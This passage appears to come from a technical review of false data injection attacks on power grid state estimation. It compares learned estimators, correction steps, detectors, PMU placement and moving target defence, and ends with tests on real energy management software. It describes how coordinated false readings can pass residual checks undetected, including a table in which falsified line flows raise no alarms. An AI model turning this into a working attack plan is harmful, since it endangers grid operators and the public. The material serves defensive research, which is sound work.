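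A learned estimator has no setting that corresponds to t. In the earlier example, the quantity has historically stayed around 100. If five meters measure it instead of one, the conditional mean that the network approximates is 101.9 when one meter falsely reads 110 and the others read 100. It rises to 105.7 with three false readings and 109.5 with five. The network never fully corrects even one false reading, and no number of false readings sets off an alarm unless engineers add a separate check.

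A network whose training data include gross errors may learn to ignore an isolated outlier. It then has something like a limit on how many matching false readings it can receive before its output changes, but nobody has set that limit. It may depend on the location and on the state of the grid, and engineers can only estimate it by testing.

The ambiguity with four meters also applies to neural networks, since a network that receives the same readings gives the same output. However, a network can also learn from past readings. If the quantity has never reached 110, the network may output 100 even when most meters read 110. Fawzi and colleagues note that prior knowledge of the state could restrict the problem in this way. This would defeat some attacks that succeed against a majority vote, but it would also lead the network to reject true readings of 110 in a rare emergency.

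The closest theorem for machine learning concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Small deliberate changes to an input can make a classifier choose the wrong category. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a system that reliably detects or withstands changes of size ε could be used to build a classifier that gives the right answer despite changes of size ε/2, and vice versa. The proof uses the distance argument from coding theory, with the size of a change in place of the number of errors.

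Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. The results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed, and later tests completely broke many of these detectors. The theorem does not apply directly to grid estimators, because it leaves out computing time and covers sorting inputs into categories, while a grid estimator produces continuous quantities. It is still a reason to doubt a report that a learned system detects nearly all attacks if nobody can build one that corrects attacks half as large.

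Research on learned estimators usually reports average accuracy on test grids. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, describes a *physics-informed neural network*, which is penalized in training when its outputs break known physical equations. This network adjusts the weight of the penalty as it trains. Under simulated false data injection on a 118-bus grid, its average error was 55% lower than that of a version that kept the weight fixed. But an average does not show how many false readings the network can always withstand.

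The pattern of the errors also matters. *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* (2025) combines a neural network with a conventional robust estimator. In tests, doubling the share of random outliers from 15% to 30% barely reduced the method's accuracy. Setting every measurement at 15% of the buses to zero increased its errors on large grids, though it still did well on small and medium ones. Good results with scattered errors are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle errors that occur together, which an attacker can create by choosing which readings to change.

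### Why operators correct data anyway

Correction is still worthwhile, because faulty readings are common in real grids and leaving them in place also gives operators a wrong picture. *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025) reports a test of a learned estimator on a simulated 118-bus grid, with between 10% and 50% of its PMU readings corrupted. The estimator's errors rose considerably when researchers left the bad readings in, but stayed low when a statistical test found and corrected them first.

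Raising an alarm at every disagreement would be no better. If each of the five copies has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, at least one is wrong 41% of the time, and software that makes no corrections would stop that often. Correcting one error reduces the figure to about 8%, and correcting two reduces it to under 1%. If accidents were the only concern, correcting two would be the best setting.

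Makers of computer memory have accepted the same trade-off. Modern memory chips contain their own error-correcting code, which in DDR5 chips adds 8 extra bits to every 128 bits of data. *Cerberus* (2026) explains that this makes chips with marginal defects behave like fault-free ones, so manufacturers can sell more of what they produce. But according to *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022), the chips don't report the errors they detect or correct to the rest of the computer, which makes the underlying faults hard to study.

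A very small amount of feedback can recover much of the detection capacity lost to correction. *Architectural Techniques to Enable Reliable and Scalable Memory Systems* (2017) proposes having a chip send an agreed code word in place of the data when it detects an error. The memory controller can then identify which chip has the problem and reach a level of reliability that normally requires more expensive protection. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) relies on similarly limited disclosure in a control system, where every signal except the residual stays encrypted and the residual is enough to detect an attack.

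In the five-copy case, software that corrects two errors can still detect up to four false copies if it reports every correction, because it then records any disagreement among the copies, even when the corrected value is wrong. This produces many reports. Three matching false copies would appear in the log as two corrections, and ordinary faults make exactly two copies wrong about 7% of the time, so one such entry would be weak evidence of an attack. But if the log also keeps the original values, an investigator can find the two readings of 100 and check them against the equipment.

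## Simulated tests of AI estimators and correction steps

No one chooses how much false data a learned estimator can tolerate, so engineers have to find the limit by testing. They mostly test in simulation, where they know the true state. A program calculates the voltages and power flows of a model grid. Researchers turn these into sensor readings, corrupt some of them, and compare the estimator's output with the calculated voltages.

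The way a simulated test corrupts the readings has a large effect on the result. Suppose software averages 100 meters, and 30 of them are wrong by about 30 units each. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low, most of them cancel, and the average is typically off by 1.6 units. If all 30 meters read 30 units too high, the average is off by 9 units, so a test with scattered errors is easier to pass.

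### Random errors

*Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* describes one of the more demanding tests with scattered errors. Its estimator is a graph neural network, which treats buses as points and power lines as links between them. Each layer updates each bus's numbers by combining them with its neighbours' numbers, and training determines how much each neighbour counts. Only 11 of the 118 buses in the simulated grid have PMUs. For the others, the network starts from a range of likely values based on past loads. With uncorrupted PMU data, the network's average error is 0.018% in voltage magnitude and 0.027 degrees in angle.

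A correction step checks the PMU readings before they enter the network. If a reading is too many standard deviations from its mean in the training data, the step replaces it with that mean. This kept errors low even when the researchers corrupted half of the readings. The simulation may partly explain this result, because the historical mean is usually a fair substitute for a faulty reading if loads vary in the test much as they did in training.

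This step compares each reading only with its own past, not with the other readings as the bad data test does. Suppose five meters have historically stayed around 100 with a spread of 2, and the software replaces any reading more than three spreads from the mean. It correctly changes a single faulty reading of 110 to 100, but it accepts five false readings of 105. If the quantity really rises to 110 in an emergency, the software wrongly rejects all five accurate readings and changes them to 100.

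Real grids change often enough for this to matter. In six months of records from a US utility, the study found that the number of network branches changed by about two, on average, from one snapshot to the next. An outage can move true readings away from their usual values. The researchers tested their estimator with line outages and with bad data separately, but left testing both together to future work.

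*Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* handles measurement errors within the estimator itself. It starts from a conventional method that minimises the sum of the absolute residuals instead of their squares, which reduces the effect of a single large error. For three equally precise meters measuring the same quantity, this method picks the middle reading. If they read 110, 101 and 99, the estimate is 101, whereas least squares gives 103.3. But if they read 110, 111 and 99, the estimate is 110, so two false readings that roughly agree still determine the result.

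The study builds this method into a neural network as a layer. For each set of readings, the layer solves a simplified version of the estimation problem, and later layers convert the solution into voltages and angles. Training also adjusts the weight of each measurement by calculating how a small change in the weight would affect the final error, then moving the weight in the direction that reduces it. The weights therefore reflect the random faults in the training data, and those faults do not indicate which meters an attacker could reach.

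The researchers added noise with 30 times the usual standard deviation to 15% of the measurements, and then to 30%. The mean squared error rose by 1% on a grid with nine buses, but by 85% on one with 300 buses and 79% on one with 1,354. The paper calls the loss of accuracy marginal, which is fair for some of the small grids but not for the two large ones. When the researchers also set every measurement at 15% of the buses to zero, the error on the 300-bus grid was about three times its original level.

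The results also show that an estimate can fit the readings well and still be far from the truth. On the 300-bus grid, the embedded estimator had a residual score of 0.004, compared with 0.55 for a plain network trained only to reproduce the true states. But the embedded estimator's mean squared error was about 60 times higher. These figures contradict the paper's treatment of a low residual as a sign that the estimate is close to the true state of the grid. The score itself may be misleading, because training can reduce the weight that multiplies each residual.

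### A physics penalty and one false bus

A physics-informed neural network gets extra guidance in training. Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Power System State Estimation using Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained one to minimise

λ₁d + λ₂p + λ₃c

Here d is the average squared error in the estimated voltages, and p is the average squared error in the currents calculated from those voltages. The term c covers values that should stay constant, such as the voltages that generators hold steady. The three λs add up to 1 and set the weight of each term.

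The physics part penalises voltage errors that conflict across a line much more than errors that neighbouring buses share. For example, suppose two buses are joined by a line on which a voltage difference of 1 unit drives a current of 10 units. If the network estimates both voltages 0.01 too high, the difference between them is still right and p is zero. If it estimates one 0.01 too high and the other 0.01 too low, the current is off by 0.2 and p is 0.04. In both cases d is 0.0001.

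It also applies only during training. In use, the network produces its estimate in a single pass, and nothing forces that estimate to obey the same physical laws.

To simulate an attack, the researchers changed the real and reactive power readings at only one bus, by 10%, then 20%, then 30%. On a 14-bus grid, the physics-informed network's average error was up to about 93% lower than that of an equivalent network without the physics. On the 118-bus grid, where they altered the readings of one of the largest loads, it was up to about 76% lower.

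The physics-informed network had much of this advantage even without an attack. With sound readings, its error was already up to 57% lower on the small grid and 83% lower on the large one, so its lead on the large grid was if anything smaller under attack. The test also resembles an instrument fault more than a coordinated attack, since one badly calibrated sensor could produce similar readings.

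It is unclear how much the physics could help the network reject a false reading here. The network's inputs are the real and reactive power at every bus, or 236 readings on the 118-bus grid. The state has 235 unknowns, because voltage angles matter only relative to one another. One spare reading is enough to detect that supply and demand do not balance, but not to identify which bus is wrong. To reject a false reading, the network would otherwise have to rely on patterns learned in training, such as the steady voltages at generators and the way loads rise and fall together over a day.

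Falas and colleagues trained both networks on short circuits at one bus of the 14-bus grid and tested them on short circuits elsewhere in the grid. The physics-informed network was about 21% more accurate than the other on average, but its accuracy fell as the short circuits moved farther from the training bus.

### Coordinated false readings

A 2026 study by the same researchers, *Learning Without Adversarial Training*, comes closer to testing a deliberate attack. Its false readings cover a group of neighbouring buses, match a possible state of the grid, and stay within the limits of a residual test. The network trained only on normal data.

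The physics penalty in this study compares the network's power estimates with the power implied by its voltage estimates. This checks that the outputs are consistent with each other, but it does not distinguish the true state from a false but physically possible one.

What is new is the way training balances data against physics. In the 2025 study, the researchers tried many fixed combinations of weights and kept the best. In the later one, the software adjusts the weights as it trains. For each of four errors (in real power, reactive power, voltage and angle), it adds

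½(wL − ln w)

to the quantity it is minimising, where L is the error and w is its weight. This expression is smallest when w = 1/L, so if an error falls from 0.04 to 0.01, its best weight rises from 25 to 100. The logarithm stops the software from simply shrinking every weight to zero. A further penalty applies whenever the two power errors, which represent the physics, have less total weight than the voltage and angle errors.

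The physics dominated for about the first 20 of 100 rounds of training, and its weight then settled at about 0.38 times that of the data. Changing the weights during training seems to matter, because a network trained with the final weights from the start had an error under attack about 3.5 times as high.

The 55% improvement over fixed weights tuned in advance lowered the mean error from about 0.0120 to 0.0054. This measure gives equal weight to errors in voltage, as a fraction of its nominal value, and in angle, in radians. Even if all the remaining error were in the angles, they would be off by only about 0.6 degrees on average. But the average covers all 118 buses, while the false readings covered between 10 and 16 of them, so the error in the affected area could be several times larger. The error also varied with location and test difficulty, from 0.0025 to 0.0105.

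Adaptive weighting reduced the average angle error by 54% but the 99th-percentile error by only 43%. The second figure would matter more to an operator planning for large errors.

The study does not report the error for unattacked readings, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.0054 the attack caused. Much of that error could be ordinary inaccuracy. Falas and colleagues reported an average error of 0.0077 for their earlier network on the same model grid with no attack, although the two studies may not measure error in quite the same way.

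Physical constraints cannot explain this result, because they do not rule out false readings that match a possible state of the system. The most likely explanation is that the network learned only normal conditions and keeps its estimates close to them. If so, it would also reject unusual but true readings. The 2026 tests included no genuine disturbances of similar size, so they do not show how often this would happen.

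The researchers also did not adapt their attacks to the network. They designed the false readings to pass a residual test, so an attacker who took the network into account might cause larger errors. In image recognition, defences that clean an input before classifying it have often done well in their original tests and then failed when researchers adapted the tests to the defence.

An estimator can be designed for worst-case measurement errors from the start. *Deep Generative Model-Aided Power System Dynamic State Estimation and Reconstruction* (2025) describes an estimator in which one network, the encoder, condenses the measurements into a short internal summary, and another network works out the state from that summary. The encoder is designed to withstand the most damaging measurement errors possible within a set size and the grid's physical limits. This is a harder standard than withstanding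 random noise, but it does not cover errors larger than the set size.

### Rebuilding altered measurements

Other systems try to find the false readings and restore the original values. *Extreme Learning Machine-Based State Reconstruction for Automatic Attack Filtering* (2021) describes an early scheme that compares incoming measurements with forecasts and removes those it identifies as attacked. Removal can leave too few readings to determine the state, so the scheme also needs a recovery algorithm for that case.

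More recent systems fill the gap with a reconstructed value. *Wide area damping control* (2025) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal and then rebuilds it. In simulations on grids with 39, 68 and 118 buses, it detected attacks with high accuracy and restored the signals with small errors. Damping control uses such signals to suppress power swings across a grid, so if the autoencoder misclassified a real swing as an attack and smoothed it out, the controller might not respond.

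The thesis *Coupled Defense for Smart Grids* relies more on physics. After locating the altered PMU data on a simulated 68-bus grid, its software searches for replacement values that fit the layout of the network, change smoothly over time, and keep angle and frequency consistent. A frequency 0.1 hertz above normal, for example, makes the voltage angle advance by 36 degrees a second. A mismatch with the reported frequency can therefore reveal a false angle, and an accurate frequency reading can help correct it.

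*Optimized Two-Stage Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Smart Grid Data* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes software that repairs hourly electricity data from industrial sites. The software predicts how much a quantity should have changed since the previous hour and adds that change to the previous value. The method is accurate if the previous value is correct. If tampering that the detector missed has made that value 10 kilowatt-hours too high, the repaired value will also be about 10 kilowatt-hours too high.

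*Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* deals with a similar problem in a simulated production plant that uses a Kalman filter. The filter predicts each reading from a model and corrects its estimate when the reading arrives. By the time a slow attack triggers an alarm, false readings have already influenced the estimate. The defence therefore isolates the suspect sensor and reruns the filter from an earlier point in the record.

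The three studies with the most detailed results measure different things, and only one gives figures for both missed tampering and genuine readings marked as false:

| Study | Missed attacks | Genuine readings treated as false | Result of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 15.9% of tampered readings | 4.9% of flagged readings | Average error of 0.0055 kilowatt-hours |
| *Coupled Defense for Smart Grids* | 4.0% to 4.5% of attacks not detected within half a second | Not among the headline results | Error about 97% lower for voltage magnitude and 99% lower for frequency |
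| *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* | 11% of runs with a falsified energy meter, none with replayed readings | Nominal false alarm rate of 1%, with no count of altered readings | Cost increase cut from 71% to 9% for the false meter, and extra spoilage of 27% cut to a 3% cost increase for the replay |

The repair figures look better than the detection figures, partly because software can repair only the tampered readings it detects. Liao and colleagues tested tampering that changed readings by 5 to 100 kilowatt-hours. If 15.9% of tampered readings go undetected and each is wrong by only 5 kilowatt-hours, the average error over all tampered readings is about 0.8 kilowatt-hours, roughly 145 times the reported repair error. The reported error must therefore leave out the readings the system missed.

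Even a half-second delay before the repair can also matter, because a PMU usually sends 15 to 30 readings in that time. An estimator that processes readings as they arrive will already have used false ones when the repair begins, and its earlier estimates will stay wrong unless the software revises them.

Engineers can reduce missed attacks by making detection more sensitive, but the software then alters more genuine data. For every 100 tampered readings, the sensitive first stage of Liao and colleagues' two-stage system catches 95 but also flags about 78 genuine ones. The second stage reviews these flags and cuts the genuine ones to about 4, but it misses 11 more of the tampered readings. In the production plant, detection also became less reliable as sensor noise, lost data and errors in the model increased.

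Even the low share of wrong flags depends on how common tampering is in the test data. Suppose a detector catches 84% of false readings and wrongly flags 0.5% of true ones. If one reading in ten is false, about 95% of the readings it flags are false, close to the figure Liao and colleagues report. If only one reading in 10,000 is false, which is more plausible for deliberate attacks, about 98% of the readings it flags are true. A silent correction step with these error rates would then overwrite about 60 true readings for every false one it corrected.

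## Simulated tests of detection and protection methods

Repair software can only replace false readings that a detector has found. Defenders can make false readings easier to find by protecting some of the meters, adding phasor measurement units (PMUs), or changing the grid so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. They can also train software to recognise tampering, without changing the equipment. Studies of physical protection mostly report how much an attacker would still have to change, or what the defence would cost. Studies of detection software usually report how many attacks it catches, but some leave out the false alarm rate.

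### Protecting a basic set of meters

In the three-meter example, a shared shift of 10 went unnoticed because the attacker could change every reading. If the attacker cannot change one of the meters, its reading stays the same and the residuals grow. Bobba and colleagues (2010) proved a general version of this for the DC model in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*. They showed that protecting a basic set of measurements, meaning a smallest set that determines the state by itself, is necessary and sufficient for detecting the attacks that Liu, Ning and Reiter described.

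If the secure meters determine the state, the attacker can't fake a change of state, because that would require changing at least one secure reading. Otherwise, some false change leaves all the secure readings unchanged, and the attacker can fake it by altering only the other meters.

Noise weakens the guarantee for small changes. Suppose the third meter is secure and reads 99, while the other two readings shift up by the same amount. A shift of 10 raises the chi-square total from 2 to 88.7, but a shift of 1 raises it only to 4.7, which is below the alarm level of 6.

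Detecting an attack also helps little if the software then removes the wrong reading. When the meters show 110, 111 and 99, the standard procedure drops the 99, even though it comes from the secure meter. The correction step therefore needs a list of the secure meters and a rule against discarding their readings. It could then estimate the state from those meters alone, though less precisely than from all of them.

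In the DC model, a grid with n buses needs n − 1 secure meters. The 300-bus grid in Liu, Ning and Reiter's simulations therefore needs 299, more than a quarter of its 1,122 meters.

A basic set also has no spare meters. *Managing False Data Injection Attacks During Contingency of Secured Meters* (2019) proves that if the set is badly chosen, losing protection at one meter exposes the grid to the worst form of attack. The study uses a greedy algorithm (one that takes the best available step each time) to choose a set that accounts for such failures. A second algorithm is for operators who cannot secure all n − 1 meters. In simulations, well-chosen sets made the grid significantly more secure. Operators could also protect a few extra meters, so that the remaining protected meters still determine the state if protection fails at one.

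Some operators may want to protect only certain buses. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) treats this as a problem of connecting points on a map. In the DC model, a secure flow meter on a line determines the difference in voltage angle between its ends. If secure meters imply a difference of 2 degrees on a line from the reference bus and 3 degrees on the next line, the bus at the far end is 5 degrees from the reference bus, whatever the other meters show. The task is to find the cheapest set of secure meters that links the chosen buses to the reference bus.

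In *Improving Control System Cyber-State Awareness using Known Secure Sensor Measurements*, Linda, Manic and McQueen (2012) simulated a low-cost method that uses physical measurements from secure sensors solely to detect when a control system's reported state has been falsified. They designed the method to have a low false alarm rate.

### Placing PMUs

A PMU measures the voltage angle at its bus directly, so in the example above it would give the 5 degrees without the two flow meters. According to *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, a secure PMU has the same effect as a secure flow meter between its bus and the reference bus, and false data elsewhere cannot change the estimated state at its bus. But PMUs at the time did not cover a whole grid, so estimators had to combine their readings with SCADA readings.

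*Hidden Attacks on Power Grid* (2014) shows that finding the best placement of secure PMUs to protect every state variable is NP-hard in general. Its method therefore adds a fixed number of PMUs one at a time, putting each where it most increases the number of readings an attacker would have to change. This is much faster but can miss a better combination of sites that each add little protection alone.

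*Minimum Sparsity of Unobservable Power Network Attacks* (2016) also places PMUs to make the smallest hidden attack as large as possible, and tests the placements on large models of the Polish grid as well as the usual small test grids. The size of that attack depends only on the layout of the network, the buses an attacker can alter, and the location of the PMUs. The first two rarely change, so a good placement should stay useful for years.

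An operator may care more about preventing outages than about detecting every false reading. *Preventing Outages under Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attack with Secured PMUs* (2022) looks for a placement of secured phasor measurement units (PMUs) that stops every combined physical and cyber attack in its model from causing an outage. The software first searches for damaging attacks and then for placements that block them. It keeps several candidate placements because one that blocks the attacks found so far may fail against others.

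These methods mostly assume that the PMUs are secure. *A Bi-Level Stochastic Game Model for PMU Placement in Power Grid* (2023) points out that attackers can falsify PMU data or the GPS time that PMUs depend on. At 60 hertz, a clock error of one millisecond shifts the measured phase angle by 21.6 degrees. The paper chooses PMU sites on the assumption that an attacker will respond to the choice. On a nine-bus grid, this method needed 9% fewer PMUs than conventional placement that accounted for cyber risks. If each bus has at most one PMU, 9% is less than one device, so the figure is presumably an average over several cases. The result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a grid with thousands of buses.

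### Changing the lines on purpose

False readings have to match a network model that depends on each line's *reactance*, which determines how much power flows for a given difference in voltage angle. D-FACTS devices can change a line's reactance on command. The control centre updates its model at the same time, so false readings based on the old values may no longer fit. Researchers call this *moving target defence*.

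A three-bus example from Li, Xiao and colleagues helps to show how it works. Three lines with equal reactance join the buses in a triangle, and in the DC model the flows always satisfy

P₁₂ − P₁₃ + P₂₃ = 0

If the reactance of the line between buses 1 and 2 halves, the rule becomes

0.5P₁₂ − P₁₃ + P₂₃ = 0

False increases of 10 megawatts in both P₁₂ and P₁₃ satisfy the old rule but break the new one by 5 megawatts, which adds to the residuals.

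The defence depends on which lines the operator changes. False increases of 10 megawatts in P₁₃ and P₂₃ satisfy both rules, because neither line's reactance changed. If the operator halved all three reactances, the original rule would still hold and the defence would achieve nothing. No such rule includes the flow on a line outside any loop, so changing that line would help only if PMUs measured the angles at its ends.

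Early versions of the defence changed line reactances at random. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids*, Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018) objected that random changes cannot guarantee effective detection, and derived criteria for choosing better ones. They also found that effective changes can add a significant operating cost. Operators normally set reactances to minimise this cost, so changing them for security tends to raise it. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025), which extends the method to attacks on learned detectors, describes the same trade-off between detection and cost.

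Changing power lines to expose hidden attacks can have little effect on power losses, or even reduce them. *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) cites a result for a 14-bus grid in which changing five lines by up to 20% cut losses from 3.51 to 3.35 megawatts. It also cites a result in which nearly 10,000 combinations of changes kept the effect on losses within 1%. But changes that barely affect losses may also do little to reveal attacks. The study's own algorithm selects lines to leave as few kinds of hidden attack as possible and cover as many buses as possible.

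*Multi-stage Moving Target Defense* (2022) argues more broadly that existing strategies still detect too few attacks because the grid's layout and the devices' locations limit them. Better device settings can't overcome these limits, so the paper works out the smallest installation of devices that gives the best detection a layout allows. An operator with badly placed devices would have to buy more or move them.

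The defence also depends on the attacker's knowledge of the grid being out of date. *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* (2021) assumes that encryption protects the commands to the devices that change the lines' reactance, and that the operator changes it faster than an attacker can learn the new values. It gives 20% to 50% as the typical limit on how far a device can change a line's reactance. *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (2024) measures effectiveness only against attacks based on outdated knowledge, and treats hiding the changes from the attacker as a separate design goal.

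Moving target defence could cause false rejections. If the control centre enters a change to a line in its model but the device fails to make that change, accurate readings near the line will not match the model, and the correction step may discard them.

### Detectors trained on simulated attacks

Training a detector requires no new equipment on the grid. In his University of Idaho dissertation, *Stealthy False Data Injection Attack Detection in Power Transmission System*, Ashrafuzzaman (2020) simulated attacks on grids with 14 and 57 buses, starting from one substation, one control centre, or the central SCADA system. A neural network with four hidden layers of 1,200 units detected 98.24% of the attacks, one of the highest rates reported, with a false alarm rate of 1.25%.

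The way he prepared the data probably made the test easier. Only a tenth of the original examples were attacks, so he used software to balance the attack and normal examples before dividing the data into training and test sets. The software creates new attack examples by blending similar existing ones, and removes normal examples that look too much like attacks. In one 14-bus dataset, the number of attack examples rose from 9,876 to 45,588, while the number of normal examples fell by about a quarter, from 90,124 to 66,980. The test set could therefore contain attacks very similar to those in the training set. The normal examples that were removed were probably the ones most likely to cause false alarms.

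The two sets also contained the same kind of attack. In the single-substation data for the 14-bus grid, every attack affected the same bus, so a network could do well by learning what normal readings at that bus look like.

Ashrafuzzaman's other supervised methods, which also learn from labelled examples, all detected about 73% of attacks, regardless of the grid or type of attack. He called this unexpected and recommended finding out why. He also warned that supervised detectors do much worse on attacks unlike those in their training data. He never ran his detector in a control room.

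In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) found that classifiers that detect one kind of attack well can perform poorly on another. They trained three kinds of classifier on the classical attack, which adds a matching change to real readings, then tested them on false readings that neural networks had generated from past data. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. Every classifier scored at least 0.96 on the classical attack. On the generated attacks, one classifier, a neural network, scored 0.00 in all six tests, and the best classifier scored between 0.52 and 0.69.

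### What newer detectors look for

Liu, Wu and Liu look for the absence of random noise in generated readings instead of learning what attacks look like. Like a learned estimator, a neural network trained to reproduce past readings tends to output an average, without the random noise of real meters. The false readings then fit the model of the physical network too well. The standard bad data test misses this because it raises an alarm only when the chi-square total is too high.

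Their test also raises an alarm when the total is too low. It sets both limits from normal data, so that 2.5% of normal results fall beyond each. If the three meters in the earlier example read 110.0, 110.1 and 110.0, the total is 0.007. Working meters with a normal error of 1 unit would agree that closely about once in 300 sets of readings.

The test detected 89% to 93% of attacks on a 14-bus grid and 99% on a 118-bus grid, with false alarm rates of about 4%. The standard test detected at most 5% of attacks. Detection was probably better on the larger grid because it has more redundant measurements. Under ordinary noise, the chi-square total should be about 41, give or take 9, on the small grid and about 356, give or take 27, on the large one. The same percentage drop in the total is therefore easier to distinguish from chance on the large grid.

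These results depend on the noise being independent and normally distributed. In tests of one attack on the 14-bus grid, other kinds of noise reduced detection to between 70% and 88%. A classifier trained on 100 labelled examples each of normal and attacked data kept detection at about 99%, but its false alarm rate was between 6% and 10%.

The low-total test should not detect the classical attack, because that attack keeps the noise of the real readings and leaves the residuals unchanged. The researchers also left out attackers who adapt to the test and grids whose layout changes.

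Automatic correction could interfere with this test as well. Software that fills gaps with predicted values also removes noise, so a batch of legitimate substitutes might look like an attack. The simulated data contained no such substitutes. In a real control room, the test would need reliable flags showing which readings came from meters.

Very small false readings are also hard to detect because they can hide within the noise. Li, Xiao and colleagues look for them using relations like the triangle rule above. Their software does not need a model of the network. It learns from recent data which combinations of readings normally stay near zero, and raises an alarm when these grow. It first divides each complete set of readings by a single number, because rescaling each meter separately, as many programs do, would distort the physical relations between the readings.

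False readings that exactly match a possible state would also satisfy all of these relations. The researchers argue that an attacker who has learned about the grid from noisy records will not achieve an exact match, and that the defender can cancel much of the equivalent error on its own side.

In simulations on grids with 14 to 118 buses, the method identified attack periods that several machine-learning detectors missed or located poorly. It worked with noise of up to about 0.01 per unit (1% of the base value), which the researchers describe as typical of PMUs. With more noise, it could not reliably separate attacks from normal variation. Missing meters had less effect on the large grid, where the F1 score fell by less than 0.2 when fewer than 135 were missing.

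The researchers do not give separate detection and false alarm rates. An F1 score of 0.8 could mean that a detector catches 80% of attacked samples and a fifth of its alarms are false, or that it catches 67% with no false alarms. To set the alarm threshold, the software divides recent results into a low group and a high group. They tested this step on data that included attacks, but on a day without attacks the software might put normal noise in the high group. The researchers also tested the method mainly on an attack of their own design, intended as a worst case.

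In *Pseudo-Feature Padding*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2026) aim to protect a neural-network detector from attackers who adjust false readings to fool it. They pad the network's input with extra values drawn at random from the usual range of less important measurements, so the detector gains no new physical evidence. The researchers hope that false readings adjusted to fool the original network will not fool the padded one.

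On grids with 14 to 300 buses, the unpadded network detected 30% to 40% of these attacks, and the network padded with random values detected 92% to 96%. Padding with zeros did about as well, at 93% to 95%, and slightly better on two of the four grids, so the random values added little in this test. The researchers argue that zeros would fail against an attacker who knows about them, but their simulated attacker did not know about the padding, and they left adaptive attacks to future work. They report no false alarm rate.

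The paper's mathematical argument is also flawed. It represents the padding as extra columns in the matrix H and concludes that false readings that fitted the old matrix will generally not fit the new one. But extra columns can only add to the readings that some state could produce, so any false readings that fitted the old matrix also fit the new one. Any improvement must come from the retrained network. Three entries in the paper's reference list have placeholder author names, so its account of earlier work needs checking.

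None of these detectors was tested against a real attack or on a working grid. Liu, Wu and Liu used load records from Texas, and Li, Xiao and colleagues used records from a utility in Pittsburgh, but both teams calculated the meter readings and added artificial noise. The largest grid in any of the detector tests had 300 buses, compared with 2,000 in the synthetic Texas grid that Chu and colleagues used. The simulations also left out most of the faults that are common in real grid data, such as mislabelled channels and drifting clocks. These faults could cause many more false alarms.

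### Eighteen false alarms a day

Suppose a control room runs its state estimator once a minute, or 1,440 times a day. At the dissertation's false alarm rate of 1.25%, the detector would raise 18 false alarms a day, or one every 80 minutes. The other detectors would produce the following numbers at the rates in their own tests:

| Detector | Test grids (buses) | Attacks detected | False alarm rate | False alarms a day |
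|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashrafuzzaman, large neural network | 14 and 57 | 98.24% | 1.25% | 18 |
| Ashrafuzzaman, other supervised classifiers | 14 and 57 | About 73% | 0.03% to 1.85% | 0.4 to 27 |
| Ashrafuzzaman, best method without labelled examples | 14 and 57 | 73% | 3% | 43 |
| Liu, Wu and Liu, test for missing noise | 14 and 118 | 89% to 99% | About 4% | About 58 |
| Liu, Wu and Liu, same test with other kinds of noise | 14 | 70% to 88% | 4.3% to 6.4% | 62 to 92 |
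| Li, Xiao and colleagues | 14 to 118 | F1 score only | F1 score only | Unknown |
| Riya and colleagues | 14 to 300 | 92% to 96% | No figure | Unknown |

If an engineer needs 15 minutes to check each alarm, checking 18 false alarms a day would take four and a half hours. Over a year, the detector would raise about 6,570 false alarms. A single one-hour attack in that year would add about 59 true alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

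If software handles the flagged data without showing operators the alarms, the attack detector becomes another automatic correction step. Control rooms already handle ordinary bad data this way because nobody could review every outlier by hand. But a silent detector alters 18 sound sets of readings on a normal day, and when it catches an attack, it removes the data without keeping a record or warning the operators.

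A better approach is to record every alarm but interrupt the operator only when several occur in a row. If the dissertation's detector made its errors independently, it would raise three false alarms in a row about once a year, and it would catch all three of three consecutive sets of false readings about 95% of the time. Waiting for three alarms would delay the warning by two minutes and give the operator no immediate warning of shorter attacks.

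A detector that catches 73% of false readings but rarely raises a false alarm might suit a control room better than one that catches 98%. If it checked readings every minute, it would have ten chances to detect a ten-minute attack. But errors are unlikely to be independent. An unusual load pattern or an outdated line status can last for hours and trigger a false alarm every minute, and a detector that misses an attack once may keep missing it. Engineers would have to measure how long these runs of errors last on their own grid before deciding how many alarms in a row should alert the operator.

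## Experiments on control-room software and laboratory plants

Working control-room software uses a more detailed model of the grid than many simulations do, so false readings that pass unnoticed in a simulation might still set off an alarm in the real software. In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) tested this on a state-of-the-art energy management system, the set of programs that analyses a grid's SCADA data.

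### Energy management software

The researchers used real software with a virtual grid of 14 substations, 27 buses and 40 branches. They changed readings directly in the software's database, so they did not test how hard it would be to reach the meters. They focused on one line with a nominal flow of 260 megawatts. Its true reading was −14.8 megawatts, with the minus sign showing the direction of flow.

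When they changed only that reading, the software raised no alarm at errors of up to 20 megawatts. Above 30 megawatts, it detected the false value and removed it, as it should. The researchers then changed several readings together so that they agreed with one another under the simplified DC model:

| Error added to the line's reading (MW) | Estimated flow (MW) | Bad data alarms | Contingency warnings |
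|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14.8 | 0 | 2 |
| 50 | 36.2 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 86.7 | 0 | 10 |
| 150 | 137.5 | 0 | 27 |
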